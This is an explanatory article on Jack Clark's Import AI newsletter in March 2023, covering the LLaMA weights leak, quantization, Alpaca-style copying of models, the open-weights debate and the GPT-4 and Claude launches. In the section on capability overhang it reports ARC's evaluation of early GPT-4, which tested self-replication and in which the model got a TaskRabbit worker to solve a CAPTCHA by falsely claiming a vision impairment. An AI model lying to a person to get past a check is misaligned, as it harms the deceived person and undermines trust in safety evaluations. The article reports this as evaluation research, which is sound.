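# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter in March 2023: the LLaMA leak, GPT-4, Claude's launch and the pause letter

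## Jack Clark, his newsletter and the state of AI at the start of March 2023

Jack Clark has written Import AI, a newsletter about artificial intelligence research, since August 2016. He co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was previously policy director at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Three events in March 2023 were directly relevant to his work. The weights of Meta's LLaMA (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaked onto file-sharing networks. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude on the same day. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in training any model stronger than GPT-4. Clark published five issues, numbers 319 to 323, between 6 March and 3 April, while running the policy team at Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build such models.

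### From reporter to co-founder

Clark came to AI as a journalist. On the newsletter's subscription page, he says he was the world's only distributed systems reporter, at the technology news site The Register, and then the world's only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. A former Bloomberg editor of his later recalled in Entrepreneur that Clark would tell anyone who wanted better stories about the technology to "just read the research papers".

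The newsletter started as more or less that habit, done in public. Clark sent out the first issue of *Import AI* on 1 August 2016. It is a page of short notes with links and a joke or two at the researchers' expense (Clark, 2016). Three weeks later, in the fourth issue, he told readers that he had joined OpenAI as strategy and communications director, a job he said came down to explaining AI to the world (Clark, 2016). He would go on writing the newsletter in his spare time.

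Clark spent over four years at OpenAI, where he became policy director. He left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic with six others a few months later. In early 2023, in a comment under an Anthropic essay on its safety views, he said that he led the company's policy team. OECD's *Jack Clark*, an event biography from 2022, lists him as policy director of the AI Index (a yearly statistical report from Stanford), an expert member of the Global Partnership on AI, and co-chair of the OECD's working group on classifying AI systems. He was also a fellow of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and, according to his site's *About* page, a member of the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic made him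 head of public benefit in March 2026 and put three of its existing teams under him.

The OECD's figure of more than 25,000 readers is the nearest to March 2023. Clark's site later gave 70,000 a week, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a 2026 biography from the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives more than 100,000. Subscriber counts slightly understate the newsletter's reach, because journalists and bloggers quoted it. The archived copy of *Import AI 319* (2023) shows links from pages that quoted its passage on AI governance as the view of "a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic".

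### How an issue is built

By 2023 the newsletter had grown from the link notes of 2016 into a fixed format. Each of the five issues has five to seven items on papers, products, company news or policy. An item opens with a headline and a teaser line, often a joke, followed by a summary with short run-in labels ("What they did", "How good is it"). A comment follows, almost always starting with "Why this matters", and the item ends with links to the source.

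A short item in *Import AI 320* (2023) has all the parts of a typical entry. The headline is "US regulator: Hey, maybe don't lie about your AI products", and the teaser remarks that the simple and obvious thing is sometimes worth stating. Clark then summarises a blog post by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, which listed conduct it would look out for: exaggerating what an AI product can do, promising without evidence that it beats a product without AI, spending too little on analysing its risks, and labelling something as AI that contains none. Under "Why this matters", he congratulates the FTC for saying so and adds that it will be interesting to see whether the agency goes after anyone in the coming months. The item ends with the link. A week or two later the FTC published a second post, on AI tools that deceive people, and Clark responded in *Import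 AI 322* (2023) by arguing that much of AI policy is a matter of enforcing existing law on a fast-moving field.

The newsletter's format makes it fairly easy to separate what a paper's researchers found from what Clark made of it, though opinion gets into the headlines and summaries too. He also tries the models himself, with a private test question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, which he put to three chatbots in three successive issues. The question is an amusing check on whether a model notices a nonsensical premise, but a single question is not evidence of much else.

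Every issue closes with "Tech Tales", a science fiction story by Clark, and a note headed "Things that inspired this story". The story in issue 319, "And the Moon was made of gold", imagines that the Moon had been worth an immense fortune. Someone seizes it and has to fortify it against everyone else, and eventually a movement forms to destroy it. The note lists "Race dynamics and AGI" among the inspirations (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the mental work a person can). It also mentions a policy conference where Clark had heard people lament that progress seemed inevitable and governments seemed helpless. The stories are fiction and aren't evidence of Clark's policy positions, but in the notes he says in his own voice what was on his mind. In March 2023 that was often something the issue's news items didn't cover.

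### What he declares

Clark discloses where he works, but the disclosures are scattered across items in the newsletter. The fullest is in issue 320, where he responds to *Against AGI Timelines*, an essay by the writer Ben Landau-Taylor arguing that putting dates on AGI is foolish. Clark says he is "in the AI timelines business" because he works at a place that influences the timelines, writes about them in the newsletter, and recommends policies in light of them through Anthropic, the OECD, the AI Index and CSET.

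Clark concedes part of Landau-Taylor's case, agreeing that AGI is hard to forecast because people mean such different things by it. He defends a narrower kind of prediction, which uses a particular research advance and a particular set of incentives to forecast that a given system will appear within a given time. He finds such predictions useful because they can turn out false. It is fair to hold him to the same standard, since several of his own forecasts from these weeks take roughly that form.

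The disclosure in *Import AI 321* (2023) is narrower. Clark says he rarely writes about OpenAI's releases because he used to work at the company and because they get so much publicity that he has little to add. Both reasons are plausible, but the GPT-4 item doesn't mention that he was by then helping to run a competitor. Regular readers would have known this from the subscription page, but someone who followed a link to the item might not.

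Clark's most useful disclosure for readers is in *Import AI 323* (2023), where he covers BloombergGPT, a language model that Bloomberg trained partly on its own financial data. Bloomberg declined to release the weights, saying that outsiders could extract confidential text from them. Clark grants that this could look like a cynical excuse but says he believes it. He explains that he worked at Bloomberg for a couple of years and saw how seriously the company takes data security, so the disclosure also gives readers his evidence.

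It is unclear from this how far Clark's job influenced his judgement. Anthropic kept Claude's weights private and offered the model as a service, so the argument that freely circulating weights are dangerous suited its business as well as its stated concern for safety. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's business interest is a reason to check it against other people's evidence.

### Language models in early 2023

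OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. In issue 319, Clark wrote that systems like it had permanently raised awareness of AI across most developed economies, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo had done in China in 2016. He added that policymakers were now looking for ideas to adopt.

Competitors rushed to release chatbots. A late March bulletin from CSET describes Ernie Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu, as the first serious Chinese competitor to ChatGPT, and notes that Anthropic had given some users limited access to Claude. Google released Bard the same week. The programmer Simon Willison, who blogged about the releases almost daily, wrote in *Weeknotes* (2023) that he had begun to expect every Tuesday to be a write-off for the next few years, because everybody launched on Tuesdays. Investors were moving quickly too. Adept, a startup that had emerged from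 stealth barely a year earlier and trained models to operate ordinary office software, raised $350 million. Clark commented in issue 321 that such firms resemble capital-intensive factories more than software companies.

The models these companies were building are very large mathematical functions that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A model's **weights** are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes means its number of weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, and the LLaMA models range from 7 billion to 65 billion.

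Size is a poor guide to a model's quality. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had shown with a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla that developers were training their models on far too little text for their size. Meta trained LLaMA on more than a trillion tokens, and by Clark's account the largest version matched or slightly beat PaLM, a Google model more than eight times as big, on a range of reasoning tests. Huawei, by contrast, trained a trillion-parameter model on only 329 billion tokens. In issue 322 Clark suspected that it needed several times more, though he allowed that he might be missing something. He may have been, because Huawei's design uses only a fraction of the weights for any one token, and DeepMind worked out the Chinchilla arithmetic for models that use all of them, so it does not carry over directly. Training on more text meant that a good model like LLaMA could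 now be small, which made it easy to copy and cheap to run.

A **frontier model** is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. At the start of March 2023, the frontier models were PaLM, Chinchilla and the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders could download none of them. Any public use of these models was through **API access**, which means using a model on its owner's servers. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. The owner keeps the weights and can refuse requests, watch for abuse, raise the price or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives up all of those powers on release.

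In practice, developers differed in how widely they shared their models. Bloomberg withheld its model's weights even from selected researchers because it feared the weights would leak. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to people who filled in a form. The chipmaker Cerebras put seven models of up to 13 billion parameters online under a licence that lets anyone use them. Clark saw the Cerebras release partly as an advertisement for the company's chips, and observed that if the models had safety problems, releasing them openly would spread those problems too.

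Open weights matter so much because of **fine-tuning**, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It costs a fraction of the original training and can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Issue 320 describes OpenChatKit, a chatbot that the startup Together made by fine-tuning an open model with 20 billion parameters on a public collection of 43 million instructions. Clark asked it for a story about sentient clocks in the style of Jorge Luis Borges and got a competent opening about brass clocks, each with its own personality and all of them very angry. He gave the same prompt to OPT, a Meta model nearly nine times larger that had not been tuned in this way, and got a series of sentences like "I am a clock". Clark added that OPT could have produced a much better story with some changes to the prompt, which suggests that the tuning had made the ability easier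 to use.

Together had also done the work on computers scattered across the internet rather than in one data centre. It compressed the data the machines sent each other, cutting traffic from 172 terabytes to 1.95 terabytes, and over slow connections the job ran at about 93% of its speed on a data centre network. Clark concluded that rules that work by controlling computing power are harder to apply when the computers are dispersed. The result covered only fine-tuning. Training a frontier model from scratch takes vastly more computation, and Together had not shown that anyone could do it over slow home connections.

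Clark described the split in AI development as one between the cathedral and the bazaar, an old comparison from the free software movement. DeepMind and OpenAI, with their money and centralised teams, were building cathedrals, while volunteer groups such as EleutherAI and LAION were the bazaar, with less money but many more people. He did not name Anthropic, which clearly belonged with the cathedrals. But he did not side entirely with the cathedrals. In early February he had complained about companies that build astonishing systems and then hardly dare to use them: "The future is here – and it's locked up in a datacenter" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *4 items tagged "jackclark"*). A month later LLaMA, one of those systems, was available on BitTorrent.

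### The order of events

Clark was moving the newsletter to the publishing platform Substack at the time, and the copies on his own site can carry a later date. Issue 321 is dated 20 March on Substack and 21 March on his site. Issue 320 is dated 15 March on his site but probably went out on the 13th. The other four issues all appeared on a Monday, the 13th was the Monday between issues 319 and 321, and issue 320 has nothing about GPT-4, which came out on the 14th.

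LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for it, when somebody posted a torrent on the message board 4chan, as Last Week in AI reported. FLI dated the pause letter 22 March but did not make it public until 28 to 29 March. In *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, published in Fortune on 30 March, Mathews (2023) wrote that FLI had published the letter the day before and reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures. Issue 323 was therefore the first in which Clark could have responded to the public letter.

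| Date (2023) | Event or issue |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and offers the weights to researchers on request |
| 3 March | A torrent of the LLaMA weights appears on 4chan |
| 6 March | Issue 319: the LLaMA leak; national ("sovereign") AI systems |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers release Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA |
| 13 March (probable; 15 March on Clark's site) | Issue 320: LLaMA on a laptop; OpenChatKit; AI timelines |
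| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude |
| 16 March | Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| 20 March (21 March on Clark's site) | Issue 321: GPT-4 as a political artifact; Alpaca |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public |
| 22 March | Date on the FLI letter |
| 27 March | Issue 322: Huawei's trillion-parameter model; AI systems as moral patients |
| 28–29 March | The FLI letter reaches the public |
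| 3 April | Issue 323: a researcher's warning that AI may out-compete humans; BloombergGPT |

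## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and Clark's case that it weakened AI governance

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models for researchers. Meta (2023) argued that few people outside the large companies could study such models closely, because training and running them took so much computing power, and that smaller models would let more people do so. The company offered the weights under a noncommercial licence to universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and decided on each application separately. It said these terms were meant to prevent misuse. Clark had the impression that Meta was sending the weights to anyone with a university email address, which suggests the vetting was not very strict.

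Meta deliberately made the LLaMA models small. The Chinchilla results show how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, but a company may run a model for years after training it once. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, therefore trained small models for much longer than those results call for, which makes training more expensive but each later use cheaper. The Chinchilla results imply about 200 billion tokens of text for a 10-billion-parameter model, whereas Meta's 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion.

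The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. The largest version beat PaLM on all but two of the common-sense tests for which both had scores, but it scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against PaLM's 69.3%. Touvron and colleagues suspected that its training data contained too few books. It was trained on 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while its rivals were trained on up to two terabytes of books.

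After the torrent appeared on 4chan on Friday 3 March, CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone had used Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA's code to ask the company to add the torrent link. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson conceded to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. The company also had GitHub take down at least one copy for copyright infringement. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

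### Why a laptop was enough

The smaller versions of LLaMA were running on a laptop a week after the leak, although some people had expected hardware to limit the damage. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI pointed out in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* that most people did not own a machine that could run the largest version.

The four LLaMA models have 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, or 117.4 billion in total. Meta stored each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so the full set comes to about 235 gigabytes, the "mere 240GB download" that Clark mentions in issue 320. The smallest model alone takes about 13 gigabytes. A computer has to go through essentially all of a model's parameters for every token it produces, so they need to fit in its working memory, and 13 gigabytes is too much for many laptops.

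On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that shrinks the weights by **quantization**. It divides them into small blocks, records a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels on that scale, so each weight needs only four bits. The rounding alone would shrink the smallest model to a quarter of its size, about 3.4 gigabytes. The file that Willison describes in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* is 3.9 gigabytes because it also stores the scales. The rounding loses some precision, but the model still works.

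Willison got the 13-billion-parameter model running the next morning. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) admits that he had expected to wait years to run a model in GPT-3's class on his own hardware. Within two more days, other programmers had the smallest model running on a Pixel phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. These were stunts; the Raspberry Pi took ten seconds per token, so a hundred-word answer would have taken more than twenty minutes. Even on the laptop, the model was awkward to use because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. It could continue a sentence about the first man on the Moon quite accurately, but Willison couldn't find a prompt that made it summarise a text.

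### From "race to the bottom" to "game over"

Clark first commented on the leak the following Monday, in issue 319, under the heading "AI governance is hard when there are lots of models". He begins with a view he attributes to others in AI policy, that each additional language model in circulation is another chance for somebody to find a dangerous ability in it, because nobody knows everything a new model can do. People with this view worry about proliferation, the spread of capable models to people outside the developer's control, and they look for ways to control both the models and the computers that train them.

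Clark argued that by handing out the weights of models about as good as PaLM and GPT-3, Meta had shortened the time between when such abilities first appeared and when they reached what he called the "ungovernable open internet". He expected this to happen again, because Meta was using openness to distinguish itself from its competitors. He described the shift from "maximal control to maximal diffusion" as a kind of "race to the bottom".

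He also wrote that he was not claiming this was "necessarily bad" and that he expected people to do "tons of great science" with LLaMA. Press coverage left out this qualification. CyberScoop quoted the sentence about rolling the dice as Clark's own opinion, without the opening that attributes it to others, and listed him among the "concerned" experts. He probably did share the worry, given where he worked and what he wrote a week later, but issue 319 is milder than the articles that quoted it.

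Clark was right about the incentive. Meta followed LLaMA with Llama 2, whose weights were widely available from the start. A year after the leak, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) listed Falcon, Mistral and Google's Gemma among prominent open-weight models. Whether this was a race to the bottom depends on how much harm the models do, and Clark gives no evidence on that in issue 319.

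In issue 320 Clark went further, writing that once people can run a model on a laptop, "it's basically 'game over' from a control-regulation perspective", and that language models had crossed that line. He called the episode a "lab leak" for AI. Nobody can recall the copies, but the comparison is less apt in other ways, because weights spread only when people choose to copy them and Meta had been sending these ones to outsiders before the leak. Clark said the effects were not yet clear and that following them would teach people a lot about proliferation.

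"Game over" is accurate for the LLaMA files themselves. Kapoor and colleagues, who are generally supportive of open weights, agree that a developer cannot withdraw a model after release or see how people use it on their own machines. They cite LLaMA as proof that limits on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. A government would have to search private computers to stop people from using LLaMA.

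The claim is much weaker for models that nobody has trained yet. Touvron and colleagues estimate that Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 high-end Nvidia chips for about three weeks. A regulator can find a data centre of that size, so control over training is still possible. Laptops ended control over use only for models small enough to run on them. A trillion-parameter model takes about 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so its users would mostly depend on rented machines, and the companies that rent them out can refuse customers.

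### Copying a rival's model for $600

LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions, but on 13 March researchers at Stanford released a version that was. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which generated 52,000 more for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the results, which took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100. In blind comparisons, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

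Clark covered this in issue 321 as "model diffusion via copying". A company that sells access to a model also gives customers the outputs they need to clone it. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, but Clark noted that criminals do not care about terms of service. He expected the "model scraping" to continue and wondered how companies would attract as many users as possible while keeping out people who wanted to copy their models. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that week through an API while keeping its weights private, was now open to the same kind of copying.

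Stanford probably didn't get its copy of LLaMA from the 4chan leak, although Clark wrote in his headline that it used the "lab leak" weights. Taori and colleagues thank Meta for releasing the models, and they were asking the company for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. Alpaca would probably have appeared without the leak. The leak mattered for everybody else, because Stanford published the recipe and the data, and anyone with the torrent could now repeat the work.

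Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 chip-hours, while Meta had used about 82,000, some 3,400 times as many, to train the LLaMA model it was built on. Anyone who downloaded the leaked weights got the result of Meta's training without having to repeat it.

Clark made two forecasts about LLaMA that can be checked. In the draft of issue 319, from the end of February, he bet $100 that the weights would be on a torrent service within six months. It took about a week, and he added a note saying so before he published. He was right, though it was an easy bet and readers have only his word for the date. In issue 320 he guessed that somebody would use LLaMA to replicate ChatGPT "within a couple of months". Alpaca came out at about the same time as that issue, and a closer match followed on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that university researchers fine-tuned for about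 $300 on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The researchers claimed that the model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, and called the test "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote.

The forecast came true in under three weeks if a replica only has to read like ChatGPT, but Vicuna and similar models fell well short of knowing as much. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Paid raters judged about 70% of the answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. On standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly did no better than plain LLaMA, and some did worse.

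The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT wrote a list, LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did 81% of the time. That imitation also sounded authoritative 98% of the time, whether or not it was right. The same effect may partly explain Alpaca's 90 to 89 result, since its judges were choosing between answers to everyday requests such as emails and social media posts.

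But the objection has a limit that is important for anyone worried about misuse. Gudibande and colleagues also tried copying a single skill, answering factual questions like those in a test called Natural Questions, using about 6,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

| Training on ChatGPT's output | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
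|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions only | 22 | 27 |

The narrow training closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger model. A criminal who wants help with one task doesn't need a general replacement for ChatGPT, so Clark's worry about copying still applies to narrow tasks. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the way to improve open models is to build better base models, because fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model already contains. This weakens the case Clark made from Alpaca in issue 321 and strengthens the one in issue 319, which was about the release of a good base model.

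The copying continued. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic is an interested party, but Clark had anticipated this complaint.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open release argued that outsiders find flaws that a developer and its partners miss, while critics answered that the same access helps people who want to abuse the model. Fortune (2023) reported that the leak had intensified this dispute within days. Kapoor and colleagues later gave the fullest version of the supporters' case. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending out confidential records. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire the models behind their APIs. Researchers can also do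 work that a safety filter would block, such as simulating how toxic conversations develop, and a handful of firms no longer decide what a model may say.

To assess the risks, they propose a test of **marginal risk**, the risk that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models, a search engine or older software. The analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the assumptions. For example, spam filters already catch many phishing emails, whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes phishing emails adds less risk than one might think.

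Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found only one that covered every step. In their own assessment, they judged the added risk low for finding software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such images much easier to produce and had already hurt people.

Clark's argument in issue 319 would fail this test, because he names no threat and gives no baseline. But the test can't settle the matter, because his concern was abilities that nobody has found yet, and Kapoor and colleagues say their framework does not cover "unknown unknowns". The two sides disagree mainly about whether to wait for evidence of a particular harm before restricting a release. Those against waiting point out that a release is irreversible and the evidence may come too late. Both sides also have interests at stake.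 The marginal-risk paper has 25 authors, including people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which release open models.

LLaMA's record so far favours the relaxed view. Willison had listed spam, romance scams, hate speech and disinformation among the likely harms, and said that automated radicalisation worried him a lot. Three months after the leak, Siegel (2023) warned in *‘RedPilled AI’* that extremists on 4chan had a new weapon for automated radicalisation. However, this warning does not measure how many people a chatbot radicalised, and it is rarely possible to tell which model wrote a piece of spam. The benefits are easier to trace because researchers publish their work. Alpaca, Vicuna and the study that deflated the claims made for them all used LLaMA, in line with Clark's prediction of great science.

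### GPT-2 and the length of the delay

Clark had been on the cautious side of a release decision before. In February 2019, when he was at OpenAI, the company announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model that November. Clark looked back at the episode in 2024, in issue 375 of Import AI. He had come to distrust policies that depend on confidence in one particular future, and preferred a few ideas that would be good in any future. He also increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development or to make large open models harder and more expensive to deploy.

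This is quite different in tone from what he wrote in March 2023, but doesn't contradict it. A person can believe that diffusion makes governance harder and that the drawbacks of the available ways of stopping it are too great.

The delay Clark picked out in issue 319 was already short with LLaMA, which roughly matched PaLM about ten months after Google described PaLM. Its length matters most where attackers and defenders use the same tools. Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated vulnerability detection as low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. A shorter delay gives defenders who can use the closed models less time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that also finds them.

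## GPT-4 and Claude, both released on 14 March: what Clark wrote and what he left out

OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the LLaMA weights appeared on 4chan. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts images and text and produces text. In one example, GPT-4 explains why a photograph of a phone with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port is funny.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 a range of exams written for people and estimated where its scores would fall among human candidates. The table compares some of its results with GPT-3.5's. The last two rows show results from standard tests for language models.

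| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 298/400, about 90th percentile | 213/400, about 10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163, about 88th | 149, about 40th |
| AP Calculus BC (secondary school) | 4 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 | 36/150 |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 3/45 | 0/45 |
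| MMLU (57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.0% | 48.1% |

The scores are uneven. GPT-4 beat most people who take the bar exam, but it did badly on a school literature exam and slightly worse than GPT-3.5 in a contest for teenagers. Some exam questions were in the training data, so OpenAI rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also admitted that GPT-4 still made up facts. When raters compared the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts from users, they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time.

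### Predictable scores and undisclosed size

A training run of this size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI trained much smaller models by the same method and extrapolated from them. It began with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and fitted the formula L(C) = aCᵇ + c. Here C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants estimated from the small models, and c is the loss that remains however much computing power is used. Each small model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the big run began, and the final loss was very close to it.

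It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

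OpenAI published none of the figures that would let outsiders repeat this work. It withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models without saying how much each reason counted. The graph of the loss prediction sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so it shows ratios but not amounts. OpenAI promised to show more to outside parties who could advise it on weighing secrecy against scientific value. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a retrospective on OpenAI's models, credits the report with a style that later releases followed, presenting benchmark scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. That seems fair, though OpenAI was open about how the model behaved and not about how it was made.

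### What the forecasters told OpenAI

The report includes a system card, a long account of the model's risks. One passage discusses racing dynamics, the competitive pressure that leads developers to move faster or less carefully than they would if rivals held back. OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring more powerful systems sooner. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

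OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked how changes to the release would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would slow the race. OpenAI released the model on 14 March anyway. It described its forecasting as experimental. It did not publish the size of the predicted effects, so it is hard to say how much a delay would have achieved. It also doubted that quiet launches work when the public can easily try a new ability, which is plausible after ChatGPT. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4's most likely international effect was to raise demand for competing products in other countries.

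### Claude and the reasons for building it

Claude had a much smaller launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes two versions, Claude and the faster, cheaper Claude Instant. Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude privately for some months, and other businesses could now request access to a chat interface and an API. Quora offered Claude in its chatbot app, Poe, and Notion built it into a writing assistant. Juni Learning used it for an online tutor, and Robin AI used it to suggest contract wording.

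The Claude announcement contains no benchmark scores and no details of the model's size, data or computing power. Its evidence is praise from customers, including reports that Claude was "much less likely to produce harmful outputs". Outsiders could learn far more from OpenAI's report, despite its omissions.

Six days earlier, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had explained why a company worried about AI would build such a model. It argues that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training according to written principles. Researchers need to see how such methods hold up as models grow, and if large models prove dangerous, somebody has to be able to demonstrate it. Anthropic thinks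 using a rival's model through an API is not enough, because work on a model's internals or its training requires the model itself.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research requiring frontier models could speed up the deployment of dangerous ones, but that a company that was too cautious would end up studying systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. By this account, Anthropic held Claude back for most of a year, during which ChatGPT came out.

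In his note *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive. It did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who he argued would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. It also did not explain why other laboratories would adopt Anthropic's safety work, or how they would react to another competitor.

Anthropic probably lost a chance to be first by delaying Claude, which answers part of this criticism. But its reason for ending the delay supports Matuschak. A developer that waits until rivals have caught up is restrained only while it is ahead, and it can treat each rival's launch as permission to follow. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful than to make them hurry. Neither Anthropic nor Matuschak offered measurements of these effects in March 2023.

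### The overhang

Clark covered GPT-4 briefly in issue 321. He attributed its gains to "a bigger model trained on more data than before" but admitted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how much data or computing power had gone into it. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size either, so "bigger" was a guess, though a reasonable one.

He argued that GPT-4 had a **capability overhang**, meaning abilities that a released model already has but nobody has found yet. Better performance, image input and room for much longer documents could combine in more ways than OpenAI or its partners had been able to try, so the full range of misuses was also unknown. Clark expected people to discover the "really 'smart' capabilities" over the following months and years, and thought the applications of March 2023 would turn out to be comparatively dumb.

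This is compatible with OpenAI's successful predictions, because a company can forecast how many of a known set of problems a model will solve without knowing what its users will think to ask. The system card has some good evidence for an overhang. One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool for checking chemical suppliers. GPT-4 used these to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Launch partners said that GPT-4 made it easier to build applications that might already have been possible with GPT-3.5 but nobody had explored.

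An overhang also limits what a safety test can prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without help. They could not. In one test, however, the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC could not test the final model or fine-tune it, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both.

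Clark's forecast is hard to score because developers soon replaced GPT-4 with newer models, and improvements from training became mixed up with the ones that users found.

### GPT-4 as an oil refinery

Clark found GPT-4 more interesting as "a political artifact than a technical artifact". He called it "hard power politics rendered via computation", because one private company controlled the weights of a very capable knowledge worker and set the terms on which others could use it. He thought it was more like a large refinery at the dawn of the oil era than ordinary subscription software. The old oil companies had eventually provoked a political reaction, and he expected the same to happen as people realized what GPT-4 represented.

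The comparison fits the economics well. A frontier model takes a lot of capital before it earns anything, few firms can afford one, and many industries may come to depend on its output. The comparison even fits the idea of a capability overhang, since early refiners mainly wanted kerosene for lamps and often threw the petrol away.

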